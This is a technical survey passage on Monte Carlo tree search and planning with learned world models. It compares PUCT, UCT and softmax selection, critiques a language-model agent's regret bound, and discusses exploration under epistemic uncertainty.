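| Targets from | Moves in training from | Moves at test from | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-step lookahead | policy | policy | 46.7 |
| full search | policy | policy | 68.5 |
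| one-step lookahead | full search | policy | 66.7 |
| full search | full search | policy | 90.3 |
| full search | full search | full search | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Search at test time added little on most tasks but made a large difference on two, Go and the control problem Acrobot.

Limiting the search tree to two steps gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban, although deeper trees helped there. In Minipacman, a small maze game with randomly moving ghosts, deeper trees made the agent perform worse.

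One experiment also changed the selection rule. The program used PUCT down to a chosen depth, then sampled actions from the prior policy below it, ignoring values and visit counts. Hamrick and colleagues tried depths of 1, 2, 3 and 6, as well as PUCT throughout, and found a difference only in Go. On the other seven tasks, using PUCT only at the root trained an equally good policy.

Small budgets are one plausible reason. With 50 trials and eight actions, each node just below the root gets about six visits, fewer than one per action, so a rule that relies on visit counts has little information to use. The experiment suggests that the choice of rule deep in the tree rarely matters at these budgets, but it does not compare softmax with UCT, because the random draws did not depend on the estimated values and PUCT still chose the actions at the root.

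At test time, Hamrick and colleagues ran the trained agents with up to 625 trials per move. The full program scored 7.4 points higher than agents without search, but its median score at 625 trials was 4.7 points lower than at the standard budget. When they replaced the learned model with the true simulator, the Ms. Pacman score at 625 trials more than doubled, partly because the simulator reveals hidden facts, such as when the ghosts stop being edible. Across all tasks, the median gain was only about two points, so errors in the learned dynamics were not the main limit.

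### The prior keeps the search near familiar actions

The value network was a larger problem. Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn regardless of the prior. Performance collapsed at every search budget, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five expansions are enough to evaluate every first move and choose the one with the highest value, but this did much worse than following the policy without search. The network had rarely been trained on the moves that the policy avoids, so its values for them were often wrong, and the search chose moves whose values were too high.

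In the theory of exact models, where every path ends in a true reward, uniform exploration with a maximum backup has the best guaranteed exponential rate. This conclusion reverses when a network scores the leaves, because uniform exploration then sends trials to the positions where the scores are least reliable.

In *What does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues (2023) tested how well MuZero's learned model predicts the value of policies other than those that produced its training data. They found that it generalises poorly to unseen policies, which limits how far planning can improve on the current policy. The policy prior reduces this problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

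The prior can strongly steer PUCT's search. Suppose a familiar action has a prior of 95% and a rescaled value of 0.5, and an untried action has a prior of 1% and a starting value of 0. PUCT tries the untried action only once its bonus reaches about 0.5, which takes about 1,600 visits to the node. MuZero's Atari searches use only 50 simulations each. UCT would try the action on one of its first visits to the node, and softmax over the values without a prior would keep returning to it.

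In both exact and learned models, this neglect is a weakness of PUCT because it keeps the search from finding good actions that have a low prior. In a learned model, it also protects the agent from model errors. So having a prior probably matters more in a learned model than whether the selection rule is an upper confidence bound or a softmax. A softmax weighted by the prior, as in RENTS or Gumbel search, offers similar protection, but the basic forms of MENTS and BTS do not.

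Even with a good prior, more search can lower an agent's scores in new situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, scores rose slightly up to 125 search trials and then dropped sharply. With the true simulator, scores rose further and began to fall only at 3,125 trials. They still stayed well below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes.

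### MuZero's successors

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes how later programs changed MuZero. Stochastic MuZero predicts chance events and can play backgammon and the number puzzle 2048. Sampled MuZero handles very large or continuous sets of actions. EfficientZero adds a training loss that pulls each predicted hidden state towards the encoding of the actual next observation, so the model can learn more from each real step. EfficientZero V2 replaces the tree search with a sampling-based form of Gumbel search.

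Other changes keep the same selection rule. *OptionZero* (2025) adds options to a program that otherwise selects by PUCT. Options are learned sequences of actions that the search can take as a single step. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes deterministic rules such as UCT and PUCT as the traditional choice.

MuZero also cannot represent uncertainty in its predictions, because it learns a single model. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses an ensemble of models, for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. The method outperformed Sampled EfficientZero with considerably less training time. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the ensemble, because the two programs also learn their models and policies differently, and a latent model like Sampled EfficientZero's is hard to learn from limited data.

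### Planners that average whole plans

Many agents with learned models do not build a tree at all. They sample complete action sequences, score each one in the model, and combine the best. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws a few hundred sequences from a normal distribution, keeps the highest-scoring ones, fits a new normal distribution to those, and repeats. Path-integral planners, known as MPPI (model predictive path integral control), use softmax weights. They give sequence i, with predicted return Rᵢ, the weight

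wᵢ = exp(Rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(Rⱼ/τ)

and take the weighted average of the sequences. The agent carries out the first action or two and then plans again. TD-MPC2, a widely used control agent with a learned latent model, combines this weighting with CEM's practice of keeping only the best sequences.

Suppose a path-integral planner samples three sequences that start with steering angles of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.6, and the model predicts returns of 10, 9 and 5. At τ = 1 the softmax weights are 72.8%, 26.8% and 0.5%, so the agent steers at the weighted average of 0.83, an angle not in any of the samples. A tree search with softmax selection would use similar percentages as the probabilities of drawing each action. It would draw one, look at what follows, and revise its estimate before drawing again. The tree search uses softmax to choose where to gather information, while the path-integral planner uses it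 to combine information it already has.

The theorems for MENTS, BTS and DENTS therefore do not apply. Their proofs count visits to nodes and follow estimates up the tree, and a path-integral planner has neither nodes nor backups. The theory that does apply is KL-regularised control, the same mathematics as in RENTS with whole plans in place of single actions. Let p be the distribution from which the planner samples. The distribution q over plans that maximises

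expected return under q − τ KL(q, p)

is proportional to p(plan) · exp(R(plan)/τ), and the weighted average estimates the mean of q. For a fixed p and τ, its sampling error shrinks like 1/√n with n samples, but a low temperature makes the constant large, because a few samples then carry nearly all the weight.

With more samples, the planner gets closer to the mean of q, which need not be a good plan. If steering left and steering right around an obstacle are equally good, their average goes straight into it. Repeated rounds usually avoid this by narrowing the distribution to one side, but the formula alone does not. A fixed sequence of actions also cannot react to what happens along the way. In the earlier example, where one action reveals a coin, a fixed sequence has to guess the side in advance and earns 0.5 on average, while a tree with a branch for each side earns 1. An agent that replans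 after each step also earns 1 if it gets as far as looking at the coin, but the planner undervalues the path that leads to looking.

### How much planning is enough

Planners of this kind often use a fixed, generous budget. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how much of that budget five recent visual world models need. The models predict the effects of actions in a learned representation of camera images. The four tasks were pushing a T-shaped block, handling a cube, moving a two-part arm and walking between two rooms. Three of the models plan with CEM, one with a version of CEM that starts from a learned policy, and one with a form of MPPI. The full budget for every model was 9,000 scored sequences per decision, or 30 rounds of 300 for CEM.

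For each pair of model and task, Li and colleagues compared successes under a small budget and the full one from the same starting positions. They worked up from the smallest budget and accepted the first one with an estimated probability of at least 95% of losing no more than two percentage points in success rate. Then they tested the chosen budget on 100 new episodes. The table shows five of the sixteen pairs.

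| Model | Task | Chosen budget | Success at full budget | Success at chosen budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LeWM | block | 26.7% | 95% | 89% |
| LeWM | arm | 80.0% | 82% | 82% |
| LeWM | cube | 13.3% | 71% | 74% |
| PRISM (MPPI) | cube | 6.7% | 78% | 82% |
| INTACT (CEM with a policy) | arm | 3.3% | 85% | 100% |

On average, the chosen budget was 30% of the full one, and success was 1.6 points higher. In 14 of the 16 pairs, success fell by no more than two points. All five models did better on the cube task with less planning, but each gain was between two and five points, which is within the noise of 100 episodes. INTACT's 15-point gain on the arm task, where one round of search beat thirty, is larger than that noise. More search does worse when a planner starts to exploit errors in its model or its score.

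The acceptance test is weaker evidence than its 95% threshold suggests, because it can stop after as few as 10 episodes. In one run with PRISM on the block task, it stopped after 20 episodes at a probability of 95.6%, but with all 100 episodes the probability was 51%. The results on new episodes are better evidence.

A learned policy helped this search, just as the prior helps MuZero's search. On the block task, INTACT's policy alone succeeded in 83% of the development episodes, CEM without the policy in 92%, and both together in 96%. The combined search still succeeded in 96% when it was cut from 30 rounds to eight, although the two versions started with different actions in all 100 episodes. Li and colleagues did not compare tree search with these planners, or softmax weights with CEM's cut-off on the same model.

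### Tree search in visual and programmatic models

*WorldPlanner* (Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2025) builds search trees in a video model trained on about four hours of a robot arm pushing objects around at random. The search uses UCB1 at every node, with average returns and no prior in the bonus. Instead, a policy trained on the same data proposes the short motions that become the branches. This keeps the search close to motions in the training data, which reduces the chance that the model predicts impossible outcomes. The simulated rollouts were 80 to 300 steps long, and planning took under five minutes on average.

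Khorrambakht and colleagues tested their search inside a learned world model. From 100 starting positions, the search with its best reward model moved a T-shaped block to within 2.5 cm of the target 69% of the time, compared with 49% for the better of two policies that imitate human demonstrations. Because the planner searched and was scored in the same world model, there was no model error, and the result shows only how well the search works. The imitation policies were trained on real demonstrations and may have performed worse in the world model. On the physical robot, the researchers show examples of successful plans but report no success rates. Their experiments vary the reward model and use UCB1 throughout.

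In *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026), a language model helps build the model used for planning. It writes code for the predictable effects of an action, such as paying for a new amusement park ride, and helps design a probabilistic network for the uncertain ones, such as the number of guests. The planner runs 90 rounds of tree search with four rollouts per new node and looks three actions ahead. Each node stands for a sequence of actions rather than a state, so these plans cannot react to chance events either, although the agent replans after every action. The description of the planner does not include a selection rule.

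Lymperopoulos and colleagues ran the same search in three versions of the model, which differed in how the uncertain quantities depend on one another. They ran 36 games of 50 days with each version.

| Dependencies in the model | Average prediction error | Parks still solvent after 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.254 | 29% |
| a chain in random order | 0.249 | 47% |
| learned network | 0.248 | 95% |

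Although the errors are almost identical, the outcomes differ, so single-step accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model supports planning. A version that used a language model to predict each next state survived in 27% of games. Each prediction took 222 seconds, about twenty times as long as with the learned network, so this version could run only two rounds of search per move. Its survival rate therefore reflects both a different model and much less search.

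### A regret bound for a language-model agent

Language-model agents have also borrowed bandit theory. Tang, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Agent Alpha*, describe a program that operates a desktop computer by clicking and typing. In each state a language model proposes up to five actions, the program carries them out, and a language model compares the resulting screenshots and scores the actions side by side, from −1 to 1. The next states are real, and the learned parts are the proposals and the scores. The search usually runs for 20 trials and takes the action with the highest

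Q_max(s, a) + c √(N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1))

where Q_max is the best score found anywhere below the action. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, it solved 77% of tasks, while the strongest competing system in the comparison solved 73%. When both used the smaller model GPT-5-mini, it solved 64% to a competitor's 54% and took 3.6 times as long on the tasks it solved. Backing up averages instead of maxima cut its score to 45%, and scoring actions one at a time cut it to 58%. Tang and colleagues did not test another selection rule.

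They also state that the cumulative regret over T trials is at most

Σ (8σᵢ² ln T / Δᵢ + 16 ln T / 3 + 2Δᵢ), summing over the worse actions

Here σᵢ² is the agent's average squared error in predicting the next score. The agent bases this prediction on its "reflection", a written assessment of the search so far. The paper concludes that good reflection makes the search more efficient than UCT.

The proof covers a single node at which every action has a fixed mean score, so it does not allow for drifting values. Its main tool, Freedman's inequality, lets each score depend on earlier ones, but the proof still requires the expected next score, given everything seen so far, to equal the fixed mean. Reflection is meant to make later actions better than earlier ones, so the expected score should rise during the search. This kind of drift makes UCT hard to analyze.

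The same assumption, that the history doesn't change the expected score, rules out the claimed gain. Under it, no prediction based on the history can be more accurate than the mean, so σᵢ² cannot be smaller than the ordinary variance of the scores. The inequality no longer applies in this form if the history helps to predict the score, because the mean is then not fixed.

The proof also covers a different rule from the one the program uses. The rule in the proof uses averages and a bonus that shrinks roughly like √(ln T / N(s, a)), while the program uses maxima and the bonus above. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the difference and attribute it to engineering stability, but it changes the result. With c = 1 and two actions that always score 0.6 and 0.5, the program's rule, as printed, ends up giving the worse action about 46% of all trials, because both bonuses depend only on the actions'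 shares of the visits. After 10,000 trials the regret is about 465 and still growing linearly. The bound would be 49, with σᵢ² = 0 because the scores are perfectly predictable.

The proof also does not account for errors by the evaluator. It defines an action's true value as the mean of the scores that the language model gives it, so an action that the model consistently overrates counts as the best one, and low regret means choosing it often. When the model scores actions side by side, an action's score can also change with the alternatives shown next to it. The maximum backup makes a single overestimate permanent, because a later low score never replaces an earlier high one.

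Even if every assumption held, the bound would be uninformative for the 20 trials the program runs. With five actions, its middle term alone adds up to 64 over the four worse actions, but the regret cannot exceed 20 when scores lie between 0 and 1, as they do in the proof. The evidence for Agent Alpha is the benchmark results, which support the maximum backup and the side-by-side judge.

### Softmax against UCT in a learned model

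None of these experiments compares softmax selection with UCT or PUCT inside the same learned model, and a literature search found no other study that does, though one may exist. Two experiments come closest. Hamrick and colleagues replaced PUCT below the root with draws from the prior. Earlier, Grill and colleagues sampled actions inside MuZero from the exact solution that PUCT approximates. Sampling improved their results, but the distribution they used is not a softmax. Gumbel MuZero does use a softmax weighted by the prior, but its gains with few trials come largely from how it samples actions at the root.

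The published comparisons of MENTS, BTS and DENTS with UCT or PUCT used exact rules or a game emulator. Their results may not hold for learned models, because the wide exploration that helps softmax search find a distant reward in an exact model can also lead it to actions that a learned model overrates. A fair test would change only the selection rule, keep the networks, prior, backup and number of trials the same, and score the chosen actions in the real environment.

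## When the agent must also explore the real environment

A fair comparison of softmax and UCT would keep the learned model fixed, but a learning agent's model keeps changing. Each real action earns a reward and adds training data for the model. Simple regret is still the right measure for a single search, but the agent loses reward whenever it takes a worse real action, so it needs low cumulative regret over many real decisions. Painter and colleagues therefore advise against BTS and DENTS when actions during the search can cause real losses.

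### Trying branches in the model and trying actions in the world

UCT's bonus and the randomness of softmax selection control exploration in the model, which means simulating branches that the search has rarely visited. These simulations reveal only what the model predicts. The agent can check whether the model is right by exploring the real environment, taking actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict well.

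UCT's bonus depends on visit counts in the search tree, and softmax selection depends on predicted values. Neither rule uses the amount of real data behind a prediction. In the video-model search of Khorrambakht and colleagues, for example, a robot motion with few visits in the tree gets a large bonus even if the training data contain thousands of similar motions.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent has tried it many times. Action B gives 0.9, but the agent has never tried it, and the model, extrapolating from other data, predicts 0.1. A search with UCB1's bonus and 1,000 trials visits B about 51 times, gets 0.1 every time and recommends A. With 100,000 trials it visits B about 134 times and still recommends A. The agent takes A, which adds only another example of A to its data, so the next search also recommends A. The agent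 gets 0.4 less reward than it could at every real decision.

Many agents avoid this trap by choosing their real actions partly at random. The table shows the chance of trying B at each real decision.

| How the agent picks its real action | After 1,000 trials | After 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0% | 0% |
| In proportion to UCT's visits | 5.1% | 0.13% |
| Softmax over the planned values, τ = 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
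| Softmax over the planned values, τ = 0.02 | 0.0000002% | 0.0000002% |

In the second row, more search makes the agent less likely to discover the better action. All these percentages would be the same if the agent had tried B ten thousand times and knew that it gave a reward of 0.1. That agent should never try B again, but an agent with no data on B should try it at least once if many decisions remain.

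### Carrying uncertainty up the tree

To tell these cases apart, the agent needs an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to a lack of data. Collecting more data reduces this uncertainty but not the randomness in the environment. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) adds such an estimate to every node of an AlphaZero or MuZero search.

1. When the search adds a node, it estimates the variance of the predicted reward on the way there and the variance of the new state's predicted value. A reward that the agent has never observed gets the largest possible variance, r_max² for rewards between −r_max and r_max.
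2. After a trial, it combines the variances along the path. For a path of T steps with discount factor γ,

 σ² = Σ γ^(2j) Var(reward at step j) + γ^(2T) Var(leaf value), summing over j = 0, …, T − 1

3. Each action stores σ̄, the average of σ over all trials that went through it.
4. The search takes the action with the highest Q̄ + βσ̄ plus the usual UCT or PUCT bonus, where β sets how much uncertainty is worth.

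To estimate the reward variance, the program can count how often the agent has taken an action in a state of the real environment. In large problems it can use random network distillation, which trains one network to copy another with fixed random weights. The copy is accurate on familiar inputs and poor on new ones, so its error indicates novelty. To estimate the uncertainty of leaf values, another network learns to predict the uncertainty of all later steps, much as a value network predicts later rewards. Because this network can also be wrong on unfamiliar states, the program raises the network's output wherever the novelty estimate is high.

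The formula in step 2 assumes that errors along a path are independent. Step 3 does not assume that errors are independent across trials, because all trials use the same networks. In the example, with r_max = 1 and β = 1, B scores 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and A about 0.5, so the agent tries B and learns that its reward is 0.9. If B's reward had been 0.1, trying it would have lost the agent 0.4 in reward, once. If the program had treated repeated simulations of B as independent evidence, σ̄ would have shrunk in proportion to 1/√N. After seven visits, B's score without the UCT bonus would have been 0.48, below A's, and the search would have returned to A without any new real data.

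Oren and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Q*(s, a) ≤ max over π of [Q^π(s, a) + σ^π(s, a)/√δ]

where Q^π is the model's value for policy π and σ^π its standard deviation. At 95% confidence, the bonus is about 4.5 standard deviations. The theorem requires known transitions and reward predictions that are right on average. It does not bound regret, and it fails for learned transitions because a policy's value is not linear in the transition probabilities. For that case they suggest treating everything after the first unfamiliar step as maximally uncertain, which keeps the search optimistic if the program recognises unfamiliar steps reliably.

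With PUCT, optimism in the search is not enough if the prior policy favors other actions, so the agent also needs a prior trained for exploration. In the grid experiments, half of the training episodes used the bonus and half did not, so the value network also got data from ordinary play. A negative bonus weight β would make the search avoid uncertain branches, which could reduce over-optimism when planning with a wrong model.

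### Results when rewards are rare

Oren and colleagues tested the method on Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and chooses left or right. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner, and each step towards it carries a small penalty. On a 40 × 40 grid, random moves reach the reward about once in a trillion (2⁴⁰) episodes. The table gives the average number of steps in the real environment until a run first found the reward, and the share of runs that found it.

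| Model | Uncertainty throughout the search | Uncertainty only in the final choice | No uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| True transitions | 10,539 (94%) | 22,801 (91%) | none of 20 runs |
| MuZero's learned model | 14,339 (100%) | 29,945 (57%) | none of 20 runs |
| Learned model trained to predict positions | 15,241 (95%) | 22,497 (85%) | none of 20 runs |

The agents in the middle column planned normally and added an uncertainty bonus only when choosing the real action. They needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many steps as the agents that carried uncertainty through the tree. The averages leave out runs that never found the reward, which makes the middle column's results look better than they were.

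The MuZero row is weaker evidence than it looks because, during planning, the program followed each simulated path in the true environment model and looked up how often the agent had actually visited those states. An agent that didn't know the rules would lack such reliable novelty estimates. The last row is a better test because the program judged novelty from the learned model's predicted positions.

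In another experiment, AlphaZero agents wrote programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and only a correct program earned a reward. The harder task was to output the input unchanged. Its shortest known solution has six words, each with 16 possible values, giving about 17 million possible programs of that length. Over 15 runs, the agents whose search accounted for uncertainty found a correct program with far fewer samples than the baseline. They were faster still when the novelty count ignored the program text and recorded only the program's effect on an example input and output. Although the agents knew the rules exactly, accounting for uncertainty still helped because their value networks were uncertain.

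### Planning over beliefs, and the limits of uncertainty estimates

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) had earlier introduced BAMCP, a search that needs no separate bonus for exploring the world. BAMCP begins each trial by drawing one complete model from the agent's current beliefs and uses it throughout. The nodes stand for histories, so the tree has one branch where B turned out well and another where it did not. UCT searches this larger tree.

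Suppose the agent believes that B pays 0.9 with probability 30% and 0.1 otherwise. B's expected reward is 0.34, so a planner that looks only at the next reward would choose A, which pays 0.5. With ten decisions left, always choosing A earns 5.0, while trying B once and then keeping the better action earns 5.92 on average. With two decisions left, trying B first earns only 0.96 on average, while always choosing A earns 1.0. BAMCP can find the better plan in both cases because its search tree includes what the agent would do after seeing B's reward.

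According to *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018), BAMCP converges to the best policy given the agent's beliefs, which only real observations can change. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) points out that the tree of possible actions, observations and updates grows exponentially with depth, and that approximations using too little computation can fail exponentially badly.

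Another approach leaves the planner unchanged and adds a bonus to the reward where the learned model's predictions are uncertain. *SOMBRL* (2025) does this while planning in the average learned model. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) describes bounds showing that this strategy's cumulative regret in the real environment grows more slowly than the number of steps. The bounds assume that the true dynamics are sufficiently regular and do not change during learning.

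All these methods depend on recognising unfamiliar situations, commonly by measuring the disagreement among several models trained on the same data. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this measure on the world model of Dreamer, an agent that learns from imagined experience. Disagreement reflected uncertainty about single steps but not the error that builds up over long simulated paths. These paths drifted towards familiar hidden states, so disagreement fell while the predictions moved further from reality. A search that relied on disagreement could treat a deep branch as well understood when the model had only replaced an unfamiliar situation with a familiar one. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in other measures, and instead trains the model to carry an uncertainty estimate that accumulates along each path.

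*EpicWorldModel* (2026) measures disagreement among futures sampled from a single stochastic model and uses it as a bonus in a cross-entropy planner. This takes less compute than training several models, but the bonus can be high because the environment is random rather than because the model lacks data. If an action flips a fair coin, the sampled futures will still disagree after a million real flips. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) avoids estimating uncertainty by training the model itself to favour transitions that lead to better outcomes than expected. The search then explores promising possibilities, but the model's predictions are deliberately biased.

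### The case for entropy

A random policy reaches more states and tries more actions than a greedy one, so the model and the value network learn from more varied data. Kozakowski and colleagues suspected a similar benefit in ANTS. Painter and colleagues recommend MENTS over their own algorithms if an agent "needs to explore to learn and discover an unknown environment", but they did not test this.

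But entropy measures how random a policy is, not how much the agent would learn from it. In Deep Sea, every path has the same number of steps and two actions at each step, so going left and going right offer the same entropy. Until the agent finds the reward, the entropy bonus doesn't favour either action, and the agent would need about a trillion episodes on the 40 × 40 grid. The search with uncertainty needed about 260 when given the true transitions. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) criticises soft value methods because they ignore epistemic uncertainty and can do poorly even in simple problems that require a long sequence of exploratory steps.

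The failure can occur without a long sequence. In an example from O'Donoghue and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 1, one gives a fixed reward that is equally likely to be 2 or −2, and all others give slightly less than 1. Trying the unknown action once loses at most 3 compared with the action that gives 1, and may gain 1 on every later decision. With ten actions, eight of which give 0.99, softmax over expected rewards tries the unknown action 4% of the time at τ = 1 and 0.0006% of the time at τ = 0.1.

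"Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference" recommends K-learning, which keeps the softmax but replaces each expected reward with τ ln E[exp(reward/τ)], where E averages over the agent's beliefs. Known rewards stay the same, while the action with the unknown reward gets a value of 1.33 at τ = 1 and 1.93 at τ = 0.1. Softmax then picks that action 13% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.9% of the time at τ = 0.1, while Thompson sampling picks it half the time.

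### When the goal is to sample

The sampling problem of Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, in which the player must match softmax proportions, requires much less exploration. For k arms with unknown means μᵢ, the target probability pᵢ of arm i is proportional to exp(μᵢ/τ). Regret can measure the gap between these targets and either the player's current choice probabilities or each arm's share of all pulls so far.

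With normal noise of variance 1 and τ = 1, no algorithm can keep its expected total variation distance after n pulls below 1/(126√(kn)) on every problem. For the KL divergence, the limit is 1/(567kn). One algorithm nearly matches both rates in n. It pulls each arm about 36σ² ln n times, where σ measures the noise, and then samples from the softmax of the current averages. Up to logarithmic factors, its total variation distance falls like 1/√n and its KL divergence like 1/n. Without these initial pulls, the bounds grow by a factor larger than ln n but smaller than any power of n.

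The warm-up makes every average accurate to within 1/3 with high probability. Each arm then keeps at least half of its target share, so the player continues to sample it and its average keeps getting more accurate, even after a bad start. A bandit player that cools the temperature too fast can stop sampling an arm after a bad start. The same rates hold if the player adds a confidence bonus to each average or subtracts one.

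Another theorem connects this to the ordinary bandit. If q is the distribution of the player's pulls and p* the largest target probability, then

τn · KL(q, p) = Rₙ − τn Ent(q) − τn ln p*

where Rₙ is the cumulative regret of the bandit. As τ falls to zero, the last two terms vanish, which leaves the bandit regret, and the constants in the sampling bounds grow. The table uses two arms with a gap of 0.1, rewards between 0 and 1, and a million pulls.

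| τ | Smallest target share, α | Factor 1/α² in the KL bound | Warm-up pulls per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 4.4 | 124 |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 14 | 12,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 490 million | 1.24 million |

At τ = 0.01, the warm-up alone would exceed the budget. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that their bound becomes vacuous in this limit. The upper and lower bounds also match only in their dependence on n, since the lower bound shrinks and the upper bound grows as the number of arms increases.

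Their theorems cover a single decision with finitely many arms, but Deep Sea shows what the change of goal means over many steps. If each of the 2⁴⁰ paths is an arm, the softmax target at τ = 1 gives the rewarded path a probability of only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹², so a player can match the target almost perfectly without ever finding the reward. That probability reaches one half only when τ falls to about 0.036, and then the player has to find the path to match the target closely.

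Related results cover choices that depend on context, with a KL penalty for leaving a reference policy, as in RENTS, which is a common setup for training language models on human feedback. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that sampling from the best policy for the current estimates, with no uncertainty bonus, has regret of order ln n. Because of the penalty, when rewards are between 0 and 1, the best policy's probability for any action differs from the reference policy's by at most a factor of e^(1/τ), which is 2.7 at τ = 1 but about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) finds that the randomness of the reference policy explores enough under a strong penalty, but deliberate exploration gives a better regret guarantee as the penalty weakens.
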